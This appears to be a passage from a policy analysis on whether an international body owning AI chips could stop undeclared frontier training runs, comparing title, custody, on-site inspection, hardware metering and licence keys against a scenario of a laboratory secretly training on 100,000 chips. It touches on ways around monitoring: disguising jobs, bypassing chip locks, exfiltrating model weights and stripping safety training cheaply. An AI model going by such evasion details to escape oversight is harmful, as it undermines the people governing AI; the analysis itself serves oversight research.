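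The body holding title could bargain for some of the operator's accounts and keys when it buys the chips. Based on the 2025 price of 16 H100s, 100,000 would cost about $3.1 billion, and a customer placing that order could refuse to pay unless the operator handed them over. But this bargaining power comes from being the customer. A body that rented the same chips for five years could ask for the same terms, while one that received title to chips already in use would have much less to bargain with.

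OpenAI has built unusually strong operator control. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards from research to public release, including isolated environments for its research models and close monitoring of models that its own staff use. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks model workloads across the company's research infrastructure and stops a model's output within 35 seconds of someone deciding to intervene. The output also stops if Control Room itself fails.

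The system covers workloads in which a model produces output, including the practice attempts it makes during some kinds of training. The 35 seconds therefore do not show how fast OpenAI could stop the initial training of a new model, when the chips are mostly adjusting the model's internal numbers. But the example does show that the power to stop a workload does not depend on owning the chips. OpenAI has long rented much of its compute from companies such as Microsoft, and a system like this works the same way on rented chips. OpenAI's staff must still decide to use the system, so an outside body would need either the right to order them to use it or its own connection to it.

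### What hardware can report in 2026

An outside body would want the chips to report what they are doing so that it didn't have to trust the operator. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated twenty mechanisms for this by how close they were to practical use, and found that the ones most useful for checking compliance with a treaty were the least mature.

Cloud companies already log which chips each customer uses, for how long and with what network connections, because they need this information for billing. An international body could use these records now, but it would be relying on the operator to keep them.

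Software can also use a job's power use, network traffic and memory demands to guess what kind of job it is. Ansari reports that such programs have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative settings. Even that accuracy would produce many false alarms if training jobs were rare. Suppose a cluster runs 1,000 jobs a day, ten of them training, and the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would flag nine or ten of the training jobs and about 50 of the others, so only about one flag in six would be correct. Nobody has systematically tested how well these programs work against users who disguise their jobs.

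Metering electricity makes it harder to disguise whether the chips are busy. Large training runs draw high, steady power for days, whereas chatbot demand usually falls at night. But a climate simulation can also draw steady power, and Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would lead to false accusations.

A meter inside the chip would provide much better evidence. H100s already count their own operations, but firmware can access the counters, and Nvidia designed them for debugging rather than for catching a dishonest operator. Ansari describes an alternative that would put 10,000 tiny security blocks on each chip. Every authorised calculation would use up part of an allowance, and the chip would stop when the allowance ran out. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would add only about 0.5% to the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Nobody has built a working prototype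 of a chip-level meter fit for this purpose.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread widely enough. If the companies had started in December 2026, the chips would come into widespread use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Scher and colleagues think development could take two to five years, but that engineers could then modify existing chips within another one or two years if governments already knew where the chips were. Until then, Scher and colleagues would rely on on-site inspectors or have the chips switched off.

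Two designs that Belfield discusses would give an international body real power at a distance. In remote enforcement, each chip needs a regularly renewed digital certificate and slows down or stops without one. In multiparty control, a training run starts only after several parties have approved it with their own keys, so each has a veto. In both designs, power depends on holding the keys, and the owner of the chips would need one like anybody else.

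### Chips are more like centrifuges than uranium

Belfield compares chips with uranium because both are hard to produce and essential to a dangerous technology. The supply of chips is easier to control, because many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each type of equipment under nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide.

The comparison works less well for title. A chip turns data into a trained model, much as a centrifuge turns uranium into a more enriched product. The Euratom Treaty gives the Community ownership of the enriched uranium and leaves ownership of the centrifuges to national property law. A body that owned the chips in a pool would be in the opposite position, owning the machines but not the models trained on them.

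The Community also owns plutonium as soon as it forms in a reactor. But title to a chip does not normally extend to a model trained on it, just as the owner of a rented printing press doesn't own the books printed on it. The states behind a pool could agree that the international body would own every model trained on the pool's chips, but they would have to put that in writing and decide what owning a model meant.

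That second task is difficult because copying a model file leaves the original in place. A model with a trillion 16-bit numbers takes up about two terabytes. Over a connection of ten gigabits a second, someone could copy it out of the building in about 27 minutes, and an inventory would show nothing missing. Belfield compares a trained model to low-enriched uranium sent from a central plant to licensed power stations, and accepts that someone would have to monitor the licensees to prevent copying and some kinds of further training. But a power station that passes on its uranium no longer has it, so the nuclear accounts would eventually show a gap.

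Changing a finished model can also take very little compute. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safety training with ten examples for less than $0.20. Even a body that controlled every large cluster could not prevent such changes once a copy of the model had left those clusters.

Nuclear-style accounting also works poorly for chips. Nuclear fuel gets used up, and every transfer changes a weight that somebody can check, but a cluster of 100,000 chips still has 100,000 after a forbidden training run. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires governments to update their chip registers, including serial numbers, at least every 90 days. The register would reveal a theft, but not a switch from answering hospital enquiries to training a new model, a switch that could take a few minutes.

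Inspectors could keep accounts of computing time instead. In a 30-day month, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours. Suppose the declared jobs explain 90% of that time and the operator attributes the rest to repairs and idle chips. If the missing 7.2 million chip-hours were actually spent on training, using chips like H100s at 40% of their top speed, they would cover about 10²⁵ operations, ten times the limit in the MIRI draft. The fuel factory that could not find 30 of its 52,000 kilograms had a gap of about 0.06%, and a compute inspector would want a gap closer to that than to 10%.

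Hatz lists other objections to the nuclear comparison, including that AI has uses throughout the economy, that much of it is hard to detect, and that private companies do most of the research. Hatz also argues that the differences between two cases can make comparing them useful. Most of the differences here make title weaker for compute than for nuclear fuel, because chips can easily be switched to other tasks and what they produce is easy to copy. One difference favours the owner, since chips survive a training run and are still worth reclaiming, while a reactor destroys much of the material the Community owns.

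### An undeclared run on 100,000 chips

Suppose twelve states set up an international body that owns 100,000 chips, and a national laboratory in one of those states runs them. The laboratory has told the body that the chips are running existing models for universities and hospitals. At 00:00 on 1 March, the laboratory secretly begins training a new model on the whole cluster.

Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100 at the 16-bit precision often used for AI. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, so assume they reach 40% of that speed:

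100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations a day

| Total operations | What the number marks | When the run passes it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Inspectors must approve the run under the MIRI draft | After about 4 minutes |
| 10²⁴ | The MIRI draft's ban | After about 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | The EU's AI Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk | On the evening of 3 March |
| 10²⁶ | Developers had to report to the US government, under an order revoked in 2025 | On the evening of 29 March |

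With bare title, the body has only a list of serial numbers and whatever reports the laboratory chooses to send. Even an honest annual report, like the one that hosts of the EU's supercomputers must provide, would not arrive until the following January. Suppose an employee warns the body four days into the run, and three weeks later a court in the host state orders the laboratory to stop, which would be quick for a dispute with an international organisation. By then the run would have reached 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations. If the laboratory ignored the order, the run would pass 10²⁶ four days later.

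If the body also had the right to allocate computing time, it would approve users, set their quotas and receive records of the hours they use. This would work well against a dishonest user. For example, a visiting company with permission to run a chatbot might instead train a model on the whole cluster. If the laboratory's staff noticed within an hour, they could stop the job at about 1.4 × 10²³ operations, and the body could cancel the company's quota. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026) makes a related point about cloud providers, which can enforce a government's export controls but could equally supply the monitoring and gradual penalties that a shared pool needs.

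In the March case, though, the laboratory itself is cheating. The body can cancel the laboratory's allocation, but only the laboratory's staff can carry out the cancellation, and they also write the usage records. An independent electricity meter would help the body discover the run, perhaps within a week. By then, the run would have reached 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. The body would have better evidence, but it would still have to pursue the same slow lawsuit.

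If the body has custody of the site and employs the people who run it, the laboratory has to submit its job to the body's own queue. Staff who notice the problem within five minutes can stop the run at about 1.2 × 10²² operations. They could do this just as quickly if the body had leased the chips. (They would still need supervision themselves, since an administrator may be loyal to the host state or to a future employer.)

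The MIRI draft would put inspectors inside a privately owned site without transferring title. They would examine the code and data before any declared run. Cameras, power and network measurements, and reruns of a sample of the declared jobs could expose an undeclared run. If these exposed the March run within six hours and somebody cut the power, it would end at about 8.6 × 10²³ operations, just below the threshold for the draft's ban. Six hours is a guess, and a well-disguised run might last much longer.

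| Arrangement | What the body can see | What it can do | Operations before the laboratory's run stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare title | Serial numbers and the laboratory's reports | Complain, sue or ask for the chips back | 8.6 × 10²⁵ with an early warning and a quick, effective court order |
| Title with allocation rights | Also approved users and the laboratory's records of their hours | Also cancel quotas, if the laboratory cooperates | About the same, because the laboratory is the one cheating |
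| Title with custody and operation | The queue, logs, network and power use | Stop the job directly | 1.2 × 10²² if staff react in five minutes |
| Inspectors on site, no title | Declared code and data, cameras, power and network use | Refuse approval, pause the run or order the power off | 8.6 × 10²³ if they find it and somebody cuts the power within six hours |

Licence keys could improve every row, once suitable chips exist. Suppose the chips need a new certificate from the body each midnight. If the body learns of the run after four days and stops issuing certificates, the laboratory gets at most one more day, or 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. With weekly certificates, it could get up to seven more days, or 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. The body could withhold a certificate without anyone's help, but it would have to trust that the laboratory's engineers had not found a way round the lock.

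### What bare title would be good for

The body would have reasons to want title even if it could get nothing else. The most practical is protection from a bankrupt operator's creditors, who normally could not sell chips that the body owned. States could also make the chips immune from seizure, as they did with the Community's property.

As with nuclear fuel, title would also give the body a claim against anyone who bought the chips from the operator without permission. This matters because chips are already sold on a black market. Gomes cites a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, or roughly 5,000 H100s at the 2025 price. But the owner's claim may not deter a smuggler who is already deceiving customs officers, and the body would have to find the chips before it could recover them.

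A right to reclaim the chips would be most useful soon after purchase because, as Belfield points out, each generation falls behind within years or even months. If the body needed two years to recover its chips, they might no longer be good enough for the most advanced training. For the same reason, withholding the next generation from a disobedient operator could be a stronger threat than reclaiming the last one.

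Ownership could also make it cheaper to switch chips off. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government might have to use its power to take private property, with compensation, to gather chips in monitored sites. A body that already owned the chips would not have to pay anyone for their value, though it might still face refund claims from users who had paid for computing time if it ordered the cluster to be left idle.

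The most ambitious argument follows Ruling 1/78, in which the Court of Justice held that responding to new dangers was first of all the owner's task. Suppose researchers find a way to train a dangerous model with 10²¹ operations, well below every threshold the states had agreed. The operator could say that no rule prohibited the run. The body could reply that it owned the chips and had never given up the right to decide cases the agreement did not mention. Economists associate this right, known as residual control, with ownership.

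This argument would fail if the agreement gave the operator an "unlimited" right of use, as Article 87 gives holders of nuclear fuel. The states could avoid that by reserving all unforeseen decisions to the body, but they could do so without giving it title. The MIRI draft does something similar by letting the head of its technical body lower the training thresholds immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approved it. It would apply to everybody's chips, whereas an owner's decision would apply only to the pool.

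### When the host state says no

All of these advantages depend on a state being willing to recognise them. The host state controls the courts, the police, the border and usually the electricity supply. If it supports the secret run, it can refuse visas to the body's staff, keep them out of the building and pass a law that transfers the chips to the laboratory. Even if the body had custody of the cluster and operated it, it would then have only a few hours or days to shut the cluster down before losing access.

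Bare title would let the body demand compensation if the host seized its chips. But if the chips cost $3.1 billion and the host expects the new model to be worth $20 billion to its economy, it could take them, offer to pay in full and still expect to come out almost $17 billion ahead. The compensation would also fall every year as the chips aged.

The other states could punish a seizure by withholding new chips, spare parts and software updates. Under the MIRI draft, they would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions and, if those failed, disrupt the project by other means. Governments could do any of this in response to a broken treaty, whether or not an international body owned the chips. A theft of common property might make it easier for them to agree on a response, but that effect is political and hard to predict.

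They could also choose the sites with a possible seizure in mind. If the 100,000 chips were divided equally between three countries, a host that seized its third would need about 87 days to reach 10²⁶ operations instead of 29, which would give the other states about two more months to respond. But honest users would find it harder to train one model across all three sites. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train this way.
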